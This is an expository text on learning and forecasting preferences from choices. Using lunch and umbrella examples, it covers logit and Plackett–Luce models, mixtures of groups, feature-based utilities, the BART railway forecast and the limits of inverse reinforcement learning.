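The model assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the agent takes A twice as often as B when those are the only lunches, it must also take A twice as often as B when C is also available. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) notes that the Plackett–Luce rule for single choices, which economists call multinomial logit, is the only probabilistic model of choice with this property. The assumption is useful because it lets 19 score ratios predict choices from all the million or so menus that 20 options can form.

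The model fails when a menu contains duplicates. When the menu is A or B, the agent takes B one time in three. Suppose the canteen adds an exact copy of A at the next counter. The copy also has a score of 4, so the model's probability for B falls to 2/(4 + 4 + 2), or one in five. But an agent who is indifferent between the copies would divide its choices of A between the two counters and still take B one time in three. With ten counters serving A, the model's probability for B would fall to one in 21. The traditional version of this objection uses a red bus and a blue bus that are otherwise identical.

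The error arises because the model gives each copy of A its own independent noise, so a second copy adds another chance that noise will raise A above the other options. In reality, an agent who doesn't feel like A today doesn't want either copy. The forecaster can fix the problem for exact copies by counting them as one option. Options that are merely similar, such as a chicken curry and a lamb curry, are harder to handle.

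### Models that let the menu matter

A nested logit model puts similar options into groups called nests, whose members share some of their noise. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how independent the noise is among options in a nest. Two copies of A in the same nest, each with a score of 4, have a combined score of 4 × 2^λ. If λ is 1, the combined score is 8 and the agent takes B one time in five, as in the Plackett–Luce model. If λ is close to 0, the combined score is close to 4 and the agent takes B about one time in three, as it would with only one copy of A. If λ is 1/2, the agent takes B 26 per cent of the time. The forecaster has to decide in advance which options belong together, and estimating λ requires choices from menus with and without the similar option.

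A mixed logit model averages Plackett–Luce predictions over scores that vary between people or occasions. Suppose A's score is 1,000 times B's on two days in three, and B's is 1,000 times A's on the third. The agent takes B on almost exactly a third of days, and adding a copy of A to the menu barely changes that. The forecaster needs several choices from each person to tell lasting differences in taste from passing noise. Multinomial probit, which Benavoli and Azzimonti also cover, uses normal noise that can be correlated between any two options. This is more flexible, but with 20 options, describing the noise alone can take 189 numbers.

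These models can explain why a new option takes more choices from a similar option than from a different one, but not why a new option sometimes makes an existing one more popular. In an experiment that Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992, people divided evenly between two cameras priced at about $170 and $240. When another group could also choose a camera for about $470, 57 per cent took the $240 one. The usual explanation is that the expensive camera made the $240 one a compromise. In the Plackett–Luce, nested, mixed and probit models, an option's appeal on a given occasion doesn't depend on what else is available, so adding options can't increase its share.

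Explaining the camera result requires utilities that depend on the menu. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) proposes a model in which each option on the menu can raise or lower the utility of every other option. With 20 options, there are 380 such effects to estimate, which is 20 times as many numbers as the Plackett–Luce model needs but far fewer than the roughly nine million needed to give every menu its own probabilities. The examples must include menus of different sizes, because pairwise choices alone can't show what a third option does. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) instead models how the features of a menu change the importance of an option's own features. For example, a high price might put people off less when everything else is expensive too. This model needs fewer numbers when there are many options and few features,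 and its results are easier to interpret.

*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) describes menu effects as common, but the odds of choosing one option over another can change with the menu even when there is no menu effect. Suppose a canteen offers a second vegetarian dish only on days when a yoga class comes to lunch. The first vegetarian dish may outsell the beef only on those days because the class eats less meat, without the second dish changing anyone's choice. The most reliable evidence of a menu effect comes from menus that the researcher varied at random.

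The obvious test for the lunch agent is to offer all three lunches. In 30 such choices, the model predicts that the agent will choose A about 17 times, B about 9 times and C about 4 times. If independence holds, the agent should still choose A about twice as often as B. Thirty choices would reveal only a large departure from that ratio, but that may be enough to decide whether a more complicated model is worth the extra data.

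### Examples pooled from people who differ

So far, all the examples have come from one agent. Now suppose they come from many people, 60 per cent of whom rank three lunches in the order A, B, C and 40 per cent in the order B, C, A. Each person always chooses according to their ranking. A forecaster who asks about each pair equally often, without recording who answered, will find that people choose A over B and A over C 60 per cent of the time, and B over C every time.

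| Pair | Actual share for the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model ranks B first and wrongly predicts that most people will choose it over A. The fit depends only on each lunch's total wins, and B has the highest total because it never comes last and wins often against C. Adding up the shares gives Borda scores of 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C.

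Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data, with every pair equally common, ranks options in the order of their Borda scores, whatever the "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as who is answering, the day of the week or the standard they are judging by.

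This means the order can depend on which questions the forecaster asked. If comparisons between A and B were ten times as common as the others, A would come first for the same population. It also means people can gain by lying. If the 60 per cent who like A best claimed to rank the lunches A, C, B, the Borda scores would become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win.

Fitting whole rankings does not solve the problem. A single Plackett–Luce model fitted to these people's rankings predicts that 53 per cent would take B from the full menu, when only 40 per cent would. The population also violates independence, although no individual's preferences change. Nobody takes C when all three lunches are available, but 40 per cent do when B sells out. Changes in the odds between A and C that look like a menu effect can therefore arise because the data combine different groups.

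Pooling people with different rankings can create a cycle, just as combining different days did for the adviser who always picked the nearest meeting place. Cai and Zheng (2026) argue in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that no single score per answer can capture the preferences of all of a chatbot's users. They instead model the users as a mixture of groups, each with its own Plackett–Luce scores.

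### Separating the groups

A mixture model estimates the size of each group along with its scores. The usual fitting procedure starts with a guess, calculates the probability that each ranking came from each group, refits each group's scores with the rankings weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. For the 60–40 population, a mixture of two groups can match the data as closely as one likes. It also predicts that everyone will take B if A sells out, and that 60% will take A and 40% will take C if B sells out.

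Another remedy is to replace each option's single utility with a distribution, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do. Suppose B's utility is always 2 and C's is always 1, while A's is 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. This reproduces all three shares in the table. The forecaster can also see from A's wide spread that people disagree about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected that the data combined two standards, without information about which standard each rater had used. Unlike a mixture, it does not show which preferences go together in the same person.

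Learning a mixture requires richer examples than learning a single model does. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations that rank four options. In the first, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Rankings of any two or three of the options are the same in both populations, so telling the populations apart requires rankings of all four. When Li and colleagues tried to recover three or four groups from simulated pairwise comparisons, they did no better than random guessing.

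Zhao, Piech and Xia proved in 2016 that even complete rankings can fail to identify two groups if there are only three options, or three groups if there are only five. In such cases, two different mixtures predict exactly the same rankings, so more data of the same kind won't help. Complete rankings of four options are enough to identify two groups. Choices from menus of up to four are also enough, according to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019). Fang and colleagues cite a result that comparisons of every pair among five or more options can identify two groups except in special cases, provided the forecaster knows the exact proportions for every pair.

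Li and colleagues lengthen short rankings by adding machine-generated answers at the bottom, assuming that people would like these less than the existing answers. On two collections of chatbot answers, their method ranked answers 15 per cent more accurately on average than a single Plackett–Luce model or a mixture fitted to pairs. The assumption is only roughly right, since about a fifth of the added answers did not score below the existing ones.

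Recording who made each choice is often easier. In the first of the two four-option populations, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D, while in the second, nobody who prefers A to B also prefers C to D. Asking each person both questions and keeping their two answers together is enough to tell which population they belong to.

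## Predicting choices among options not in the examples

The lunch data give lunches A, B and C scores of 4, 2 and 1, but no score to a lunch D that the agent has never compared with anything. A model can still score D if it bases scores on the lunches' features instead of their names. Suppose all four lunches cost the same and differ only in distance: A is 5 minutes' walk away, B is 10, C is 15 and D is 20. From A to C, each extra five minutes halves the score, so D's score should be 0.5, and the model predicts that the agent will choose A over D eight times out of nine.

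This prediction assumes that distance explains the preference. If A is also the tastiest lunch and C the blandest, taste could explain the same scores, and a delicious lunch 20 minutes away might score higher than all three. Three lunches supply only two independent differences in utility, so a model with three or more feature weights can fit them in infinitely many ways. To tell which features matter, the forecaster needs examples in which they vary separately.

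### Turning comparisons into a classification problem

The simplest feature-based utility is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The agent prefers one lunch to another if the first lunch's total is higher, or equivalently, if the weighted sum of the differences between their features is positive. The model therefore needs only those differences.

Hüllermeier and Słowiński explain how to turn preference learning into ordinary classification. For each comparison, the forecaster subtracts the features of the rejected option from those of the chosen one and labels the resulting list of numbers, or vector, +1. The forecaster then reverses the vector's signs and labels the result −1. Any method that learns to separate two classes with a weighted sum can then find the weight of each feature.

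Suppose an agent makes two choices between lunches that differ in price and walking time:

| Chosen | Rejected | Difference (dollars, minutes) | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8, 5 minutes | $6, 15 minutes | (2, −10) | A minute is worth more than $0.20 |
| $6, 10 minutes | $9, 5 minutes | (−3, 5) | A minute is worth less than $0.60 |

The agent paid $2 more to save ten minutes, but refused to pay $3 more to save five. Saving a minute is therefore worth between $0.20 and $0.60 to the agent. The forecaster doesn't have to assume that the agent dislikes paying and walking, because a linear utility fits both choices only if both weights are negative.

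Now the canteen offers two lunches the agent has never seen, one at $8 and 5 minutes and the other at $7 and 10 minutes. The difference is (1, −5), exactly half of the first vector in the table, so every linear utility that fits the first choice also favours the $8 lunch. If the closer lunch costs $9 instead, the difference is (2, −5), and the agent should take it only if a minute is worth more than $0.40. The two earlier choices don't determine whether it is. A standard classifier would still predict a choice, because it picks one set of weights from all those that fit.

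When choices are noisy, the usual classifier is logistic regression on the difference vectors. This is the Bradley–Terry model with each option's score set to e raised to its weighted sum. The same substitution in the Plackett–Luce model lets the forecaster learn weights from rankings and from choices among more than two options.

### Predictions that every fitting utility shares

In a linear utility, each extra minute of walking lowers the utility by the same amount. The UTA method, which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published in 1982, removes this restriction by giving each feature its own curve, made of straight segments, and adding the values from the curves. The curves can have any shape as long as they never rise when the feature gets worse. The unknowns are the heights of the curves at the points where the segments meet. Each comparison puts a linear constraint on those heights, so the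 standard technique of linear programming can find curves that reproduce the comparisons as closely as possible.

Usually many sets of curves do this equally well, and UTA returns only one of them. Robust ordinal regression, developed by Greco and colleagues in 2008, considers them all. As Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe it, a preference is "necessary" if it holds under every utility function that fits the examples and "possible" if it holds under at least one. To test whether the agent must like X at least as much as Y, the method requires Y to have the higher utility and checks whether any utility function still fits the examples. If none does, the preference is necessary.

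Among linear utilities, the preference for the $8 lunch over the $7 one is necessary, because the agent would prefer the $7 lunch only if it valued a minute at less than $0.20. Between the $9 lunch and the $7 one, both preferences are possible: an agent that values a minute at $0.30 would take the $7 lunch, and one that values it at $0.50 would take the $9 lunch. A good next question for the forecaster is which of those two lunches the agent would take, since either answer halves the range of possible values for a minute.

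Which predictions are necessary depends on which utilities the forecaster allows. Suppose an agent doesn't mind walking for up to 10 minutes but would pay $3 to avoid a 15-minute walk. This agent would make both of the recorded choices, yet would take the $7 lunch 10 minutes away over the $8 lunch 5 minutes away. So if the forecaster allows curved utilities, the prediction that seemed certain is only possible. Some predictions remain necessary. The agent must still prefer a $7 lunch 5 minutes away to a $6 lunch 15 minutes away, because it chose the $8 lunch over that $6 lunch, and the $7 lunch is cheaper than the $8 one and just as close.

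When the examples allow either preference, a forecaster can randomly draw many utilities that fit them and count how many favour each option. If every value of a minute between $0.20 and $0.60 is equally likely, half of the draws favour the $9 lunch. The forecaster could equally well describe the agent by how many minutes they would walk to save a dollar, which is between 1.67 and 5. If every value in that range is equally likely instead, only a quarter of the draws favour the $9 lunch. The percentage therefore depends partly on how the forecaster set up the problem, and it cannot replace asking the agent.

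These methods come from a field in which an analyst interviews one decision-maker at length, so they treat each comparison as reliable, and a single mistaken choice can make them fail. If the agent once chooses the lunch at $6 and 15 minutes over one at $7 and 5 minutes, no utility of this kind fits all three choices. The analyst can then ask the agent to revise an answer, accept some error or try a more complicated model. Logistic regression is a better tool for an agent who reverses a third of their choices between lunches A and B, because that agent would cause such conflicts constantly.

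### Gaussian processes and neural networks

Adding up separate curves still can't represent features whose effects depend on each other, such as a walk that matters only when it rains. A Gaussian process is more flexible because it assumes no formula for utility, only that options with similar features probably have similar utilities. It treats the utilities of any set of options as a draw from a joint normal distribution, in which the correlation between two options' utilities falls as their features become less similar. Comparisons make some draws more plausible than others, and the updated distribution gives every option, including new ones, an average utility and a standard deviation.

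The standard deviation measures the model's uncertainty about an option's utility. If the utilities of two lunches have a correlation of 0.9, learning one exactly would cut the standard deviation of the other by 56 per cent, compared with only half of one per cent if the correlation were 0.1. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that these estimates help in choosing the next question. The forecaster can also use them to spot options unlike any in the examples. A linear model that has seen only lunches from $6 to $9 will extend its straight line to a $30 lunch without indicating any uncertainty. A typical Gaussian process will return a wide range around an average utility. This better reflects the lack of examples at that price, but it also means that the model hasn't learned that very expensive lunches are unattractive.

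Neural networks can learn utilities from pairs too. In 1989 Gerald Tesauro introduced comparison training, which uses two copies of a network with the same weights. Each copy takes one option and outputs a number, and training adjusts the shared weights so that the preferred option gets the higher number. After training, one copy is enough to score a single option. A network that instead takes both options at once and learns which is preferred may give contradictory results when their order is swapped. Subtracting its output for the swapped pair from its output for the original pair prevents this.

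The reward models that developers use to train language models learn, like Tesauro's networks, to score single answers from people's comparisons of pairs. The network takes the text of an answer as input, so nobody has to list the features of a good answer. It can score millions of answers that nobody has compared. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the modelling is much the same as for preferences among ordinary objects, except that the objects are sequences of situations and actions.

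### When the situation has the features

In label ranking, the features describe the occasion, so a utility model needs a separate function for each option. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe two ways to learn these functions.

Constraint classification also turns comparisons into vectors. Suppose a canteen always serves lunches A, B and C. Each day has two features. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 on cold days and 0 on others. Each comparison becomes a vector with a block of two numbers for each lunch. If the agent takes C over A on a cold day, the day's features go into C's block and their negatives into A's, which gives (−1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1). A warm-day choice of A over C gives (1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0). A single classifier learns six weights from these vectors, and the two weights for each lunch define its utility function.

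The other is to let the scores in a Plackett–Luce model depend on the situation. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 1 on warm days, and the model learns that cold weather halves A's score and quadruples C's. The cold-day scores are then 2, 2 and 4, and the probability of choosing C from the full menu rises from one in seven to one in two.

A forecaster can also do without utility functions by training a separate classifier for each pair of options and ranking the options by their Borda scores. If the classifiers' probabilities are right, this ranking minimizes the expected sum of squared errors in the options' positions, a common measure of ranking error.

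None of these methods can rank a new lunch. To do that, a model needs features of both the lunch and the day, and often combinations of the two. A feature such as "hot dish on a cold day" would let it predict that a soup the canteen has never served will sell well in January. Machine learning researchers call this dyad ranking, but economists have used features of people and options together since the 1970s.

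### Forecasting demand for an unbuilt railway

The best-known early test involved a new option, the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) electric rail system that San Francisco was building in the early 1970s. The economist Daniel McFadden wanted to forecast how many commuters would use it. Planners at the time relied on gravity models, which predict the traffic between two districts from their sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden instead modelled the choices of individual travellers, using details such as the distance to a bus stop and the time spent waiting. His team surveyed commuters before the line opened and interviewed them again in 1975.

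McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that the official forecast was for BART to carry about 15 per cent of work trips, that his team forecast 6.3 per cent, and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. BART's own forecast of total passengers was also too high, at 258,500 against an actual 131,400, according to another article in Access Magazine (2016).

McFadden added that the team had been "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent, because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977), by McFadden's collaborator Kenneth Train, shows the size of such errors. Train fitted a model to the choices of 771 workers who, before BART opened, could drive alone, share a car, or take a bus that they reached on foot or by car. The weights work like those in the lunch example.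 Dividing the weight on walking time by the weight on cost shows that workers disliked a minute of walking as much as losing 2.43 minutes' wages.

To add BART, Train calculated its travel times and costs for each worker. The model's features leave out other qualities of a form of transport, such as comfort. Train had to guess these for BART, and assumed that in these respects driving to BART was like driving to a bus and the other ways of using BART were like walking to a bus. The table compares the predictions with what a new sample of workers did after BART opened.

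| Way to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Shared car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% |

This model predicted that 12.3 per cent of the sample would take BART, but only 6.8 per cent did. It overestimated only the number of people who would walk to the station, predicting about 48 when there were four. It predicted too few people reaching BART by bus or car.

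Train found that little of the error came from treating similar forms of transport as independent options, the problem of the duplicate lunch. Two models without that assumption still overpredicted public transport by 35 and 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the original. People also didn't seem to value a minute on BART differently from a minute on a bus. But when Train fitted the model again to choices made after BART opened, walking to BART was less attractive than walking to a bus, for reasons the measured features didn't explain. The choices recorded before the opening could not have revealed this. Some of the other errors probably arose because the walking times to buses in the later sample were too short.

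A match between 6.3 and 6.2 per cent is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total. The approach still produced a forecast for a railway nobody had ridden, which a model of names could not do, and most of Train's errors for familiar forms of transport were small.

### Four models and five ways of choosing

Flexible models have since become more accurate than discrete choice models like McFadden's, at least when the options are familiar. *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (2021) found that deep neural networks and ensembles (combinations of many simple models) were best at predicting how people travel. Discrete choice models were only 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate.

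Which model is best depends on how the agent chooses. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, simulated agents that follow five rules:

- a linear utility;
- a utility in which each further improvement in a feature matters less;
- an ideal point, where the best value of a feature is in the middle, as with the size of a car;
- a lexicographic semiorder, which decides on the most important feature and ignores differences too small to notice;
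- an accumulator, which gathers evidence over time and pays more attention to features on which the options are similar.

Four models were trained on each agent's choices between two options and tested on 1,500 new choices: logistic regression, an additive model with a smooth curve for each feature, a Tesauro-style twin neural network, and a Gaussian process.

| The agent's rule | Best model with 300 examples | Best model with 10 to 100 examples |
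|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | Additive | Additive |
| Diminishing improvements | Gaussian process | Additive |
| Ideal point | Gaussian process | Gaussian process |
| Lexicographic semiorder | Neural network | Additive |
| Accumulator | Additive | Gaussian process |

No model scored best throughout. Logistic regression never came first, even for agents with a linear utility, which is the form it assumes. This is probably because it was fitted without the penalty on extreme estimates that was used for the additive model. Every model had difficulty predicting the choices of the ideal-point agents, partly because these agents had weak preferences, so their choices were mostly noise. With 10 to 100 examples, the best score for these agents was 2,056, on a measure where lower is better and a coin toss would get about 2,109.

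Cao and colleagues also tested the models on 822 real people, each of whom had made 16 choices between two energy policies. The policies differed in their sources of electricity, monthly bills, greenhouse gas emissions and air pollution. For each person, the models learned from ten choices and predicted the other six. The neural network and the Gaussian process both scored 13.4 (lower is better), logistic regression scored 17.5, and the additive model scored 20.1. A coin toss would score about 15.5, so logistic regression and the additive model did worse than guessing, even though the additive model had won most often in the simulations.

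Logistic regression's poor score is misleading. It usually picked the right policy in five or six of the six test choices, as the neural network did, but it was overconfident. For 78 per cent of people, it gave at least one option a probability of 0 or 1, which left its score undefined. This happens because a model with four weights can often fit ten choices perfectly, and maximum likelihood then pushes the weights towards infinity. A prior on the weights would probably have fixed most of the problem. With so few examples, constraining the weights may matter as much as choosing the right model.

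### When no model in the class fits

More data can't help if the model cannot represent the shape of the agent's utility. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied how large the resulting error can be. They considered people who rate something on several criteria and then give it an overall score, such as hotel guests or reviewers of scientific papers. They assumed only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score.

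Linear models can't represent an evaluator who weighs criteria differently at different rating levels. Suppose an evaluator gives a higher overall score to ratings of 1 and 2 on two criteria than to ratings of 2 and 1. A linear model must then give the second criterion more weight, so it must also score 2 and 3 above 3 and 2. A real evaluator might reverse that order once both ratings are decent. In one study that Kitch and Shah cite, 10 of 20 people asked how to prioritise patients for kidneys used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

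Kitch and Shah proved that the same kind of conflict arises in a much broader class of models, in which the forecaster can rescale each criterion nonlinearly, multiply any criteria together, and rescale the final result nonlinearly. For some evaluators, even the best model in this class has an average squared error above a fixed constant, however many criteria and rating levels there are. Up to a constant factor, that is as bad as guessing. For a somewhat smaller class without the products, they proved that even the best model can put a fixed fraction of all pairs in the wrong order. These worst-case proofs show that such evaluators could exist, but not that they are common or how large the constants are.

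A more practical danger is misreading the weights. Suppose an agent rates a lunch 1 if it is both cheap and near, and 0 otherwise, so the two features matter equally. The example set has 10 lunches that are cheap and near, 30 that are cheap but far, and 10 that are near but expensive. Fitting a weighted sum by least squares, without a constant term, gives cheapness a weight of 1/7 and nearness a weight of 3/7. Nearness looks three times as important only because the examples contain more cheap but far lunches than near but expensive ones. Kitch and Shah show that an imbalance like this can even reverse the order of importance when the data contain no noise.

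Their remedy is to fit a function that can take any shape as long as it never falls when a rating improves, with a penalty for departing from a straight line. They choose the size of the penalty by testing several values on ratings not used in the fitting. If the evaluator's utility is linear, the method does nearly as well as linear regression. If it isn't, the error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of criteria grows. With six criteria, halving the guaranteed error takes about 64 times as much data.

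In simulations where only the worst of two weighted ratings counted, linear regression's error was 1.2 times that of the new method with 50 examples and over 13 times with 1,000. The gains on real hotel ratings from Tripadvisor were smaller. Using up to 371,000 reviews and six criteria, Kitch and Shah eliminated up to 69 per cent of the error that a better model could remove. But most of the total error came from noise and disagreement between guests, so the predictions improved only modestly. A linear model is therefore almost as good for predicting the next hotel score, though the new method offers more to someone who wants to know what guests care about.

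### One utility function for many kinds of choice

Lunches are easy to compare because each has a price and a walking time. A gamble, a delayed payment and a gift to a stranger have few features in common, so economists normally build a separate model for each. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) tried to cover them all with one utility function.

The data came from 1,000 American adults who each completed 26 lists of choices about matters such as risk, waiting, losses and sharing money. Each row of a list offers two options, and the terms change from row to row. A person's answer is the row at which they switch from one option to the other. Aguiar predicted this row using TabFM, a Google model trained on artificial tables to fill in missing entries in new tables. Without retraining the model, Aguiar gave it the person's other answers and the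 complete answers of 100 other people.

TabFM turns each case into 2,048 numbers before it makes a prediction. Aguiar replaced TabFM's final step with one formula, used for all 26 lists, that converts those numbers into an ideal switching point. A switching point's utility falls with its distance from the ideal.

| Method | Predictions within two rows of the person's answer |
|---|---|
| TabFM's own final step | 71.0% |
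| One utility function | 65.8% |
| One utility function, fitted without the kind of choice being predicted | 63.2% |
| Median answer of other people | 40.4% |

The third row shows that a formula fitted to choices about, say, risk and losses also works for choices about waiting. The predictive information comes from each person's pattern of answers. In a related test, shuffling the other answers between people cut TabFM's own accuracy from 70 to 32 per cent, and age, income and similar details were nearly useless without the choices.

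The results in the table overstate how well the method handles something new. TabFM was given 100 other people's answers to the same list, and usually the person's own answers to similar lists. When Aguiar hid all of a person's answers of the same kind, TabFM's accuracy with its own final step fell to 46 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the median.

The formula is also a utility function only in a weak sense. Any method that predicts a number can be rewritten as a utility that peaks at that number, so the utility adds no information about why the person switches there. It ranks the possible answers to a list, but it doesn't score the gambles and payments themselves. Aguiar acknowledges that applying the approach to new menus would require a way to compute each option's utility from its features. The simple lunch model already does this, so it can score a $7 lunch 12 minutes away without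 anyone else's opinion of it.

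## From a learned preference to a predicted decision

In the lunch models, the agent takes the lunch with the highest utility, apart from noise. This is reasonable for lunches because the agent knows what it will get. Other choices also depend on what the agent believes, how far ahead it plans and what mistakes it makes, so a forecaster who has learned the agent's preferences correctly can still predict the wrong choice.

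Suppose an agent loses 2 units of utility by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting wet, and thinks the chance of rain is 10 per cent. The expected loss from going without the umbrella is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than 2, so the agent leaves it at home. A second agent minds getting wet much less but thinks rain is much more likely, and also leaves the umbrella at home. Then both hear, and believe, that the chance of rain is 50 per cent.

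| | Cost of getting wet | Believed chance of rain | Expected cost without umbrella | Expected cost at 50% | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 10 | 10% | 1 | 5 | Takes it |
| Second agent | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | Leaves it |

The forecaster could not have predicted from the earlier choices which agent would change its mind, but could have done so by asking each agent how likely it thought rain was.

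Short-sighted planning and mistakes can both hide an agent's preferences. An agent that hates getting wet will still leave its umbrella at home before an afternoon storm if it checks only whether it is raining now. A forgetful agent will leave its umbrella behind on some days whatever the weather forecast. Someone who sees only which mornings each agent took an umbrella could wrongly infer that neither minds the rain.

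### What behaviour alone cannot show

Inverse reinforcement learning, the field of Ng and Russell's paper on inferring goals from behaviour, addresses a general form of this problem. It infers a reward function from a sequence of actions, each of which can affect what the agent can do later. This requires a decision model, an assumption about how the agent gets from rewards to actions. The simplest is that the agent always acts optimally. Another common one, Boltzmann rationality, is the Plackett–Luce rule with an action's future consequences included in its utility. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) framed the problem in terms of preferences. They estimated an agent's rewards together with how closely its actions followed them, and recovered the preferences accurately even when the agent acted suboptimally.

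That success depended on having the right kind of decision model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without one. They describe an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases. Their first result is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway. Observation alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

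When many explanations fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. Here are three absurd explanations of the first umbrella agent:

- It wants nothing, and acts as it does by rote.
- At every moment it wants to do exactly what it does, and it always succeeds.
- At every moment it wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and it always fails.

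Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The sensible explanation has to generate the agent's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. But each absurd explanation needs only that program and a few more lines. This holds even if the shortest way to describe the behaviour goes through the agent's real wants and biases, since the extra lines can run that description and relabel the result as a habit. (One could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but that would require knowing it already.)

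They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and errors would need many such details. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex is a conjecture, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because a preference for simplicity won't pick out the sensible explanation if the absurd ones are equally simple.

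In a fourth rival explanation, the agent wants to get wet but chooses whatever it expects to serve that aim worst. This explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and it predicts the same choice in every situation, including after a new forecast. Using it would therefore not make the predictions worse, but a helper who acted on it would hide the umbrella from an agent that wants to stay dry.

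Forecasting is difficult when several explanations fit the recorded choices but predict different new ones. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's behaviour in every situation, which would leave nothing to forecast. A real forecaster has seen the agent on some mornings and has to predict what it will do on others. The explanation "It acts by rote" doesn't help with this, and the two accounts in the umbrella table lead to opposite predictions.

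### Do modest assumptions solve the problem?

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They hope that a few minimal assumptions, plus enough data, would make it possible to work out the rest.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this hope in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. That isn't enough by itself, because an agent that consistently pursues the opposite of what it wants also satisfies it. They therefore added a second assumption, either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks and can learn its biases from those.

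The simulated agents moved around a grid with good and bad squares, where any step might slip sideways. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to plan as an agent did, then worked backwards through the network to find the rewards that best explained the agent's actions.

Learning the biases could give better results than assuming the wrong ones. But the network was an inaccurate planner, and its inaccuracy worsened the results far more than learning the biases improved them. An exact calculation with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better, even when the network was given some tasks with known rewards. The network, rather than the assumptions, limited performance, so a better network might reverse the result. Shah and colleagues recommended combining known human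 biases with data.

Using known biases means accepting a decision model that is only roughly right, and a small error in the model can greatly change the inferred preference. Suppose a third agent takes the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 2 per cent, and carrying it has a disutility of 2. If the agent accepts the forecast, the disutility of getting wet must be 2/0.02 = 100. If it exaggerates small risks and treats 2 per cent as 4, the disutility is only 2/0.04 = 50, so a difference of two percentage points changes the inferred value by a factor of two.

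Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analysed such errors for the standard decision models. They measured the distance between the inferred and true reward functions on a scale where zero means that both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. They concluded that very mild errors in the decision model can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards. They count a model as robust only if the error in the inferred reward stays small for every reward function the observer considers possible. This is a worst-case standard, so typical errors may be smaller.

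These errors are also less serious for forecasting than for finding out what someone wants. Suppose the third agent buys a heavier umbrella, and carrying it has a disutility of 4. If getting wet has a disutility of 100, the agent will take the umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 4 per cent. If getting wet has a disutility of 50 and the agent doubles small risks, it will take the umbrella when its own estimate is above 8 per cent, which also corresponds to a forecast above 4 per cent. The error in the preference and the error in the decision model cancel as long as the agent misreads forecasts in the same way. If someone taught the agent to read forecasts correctly, the predictions would differ.

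### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) adds two failings to the decision model, false beliefs and the kind of inconsistency over time that leads to procrastination. It represents this inconsistency by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of an outcome *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only 110/2 = 55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days, worth 110/32 = 3.44, to $100 in 30 days, worth 100/31 = 3.23. An agent that plans to wait for the larger sum will therefore change its mind on day 30.

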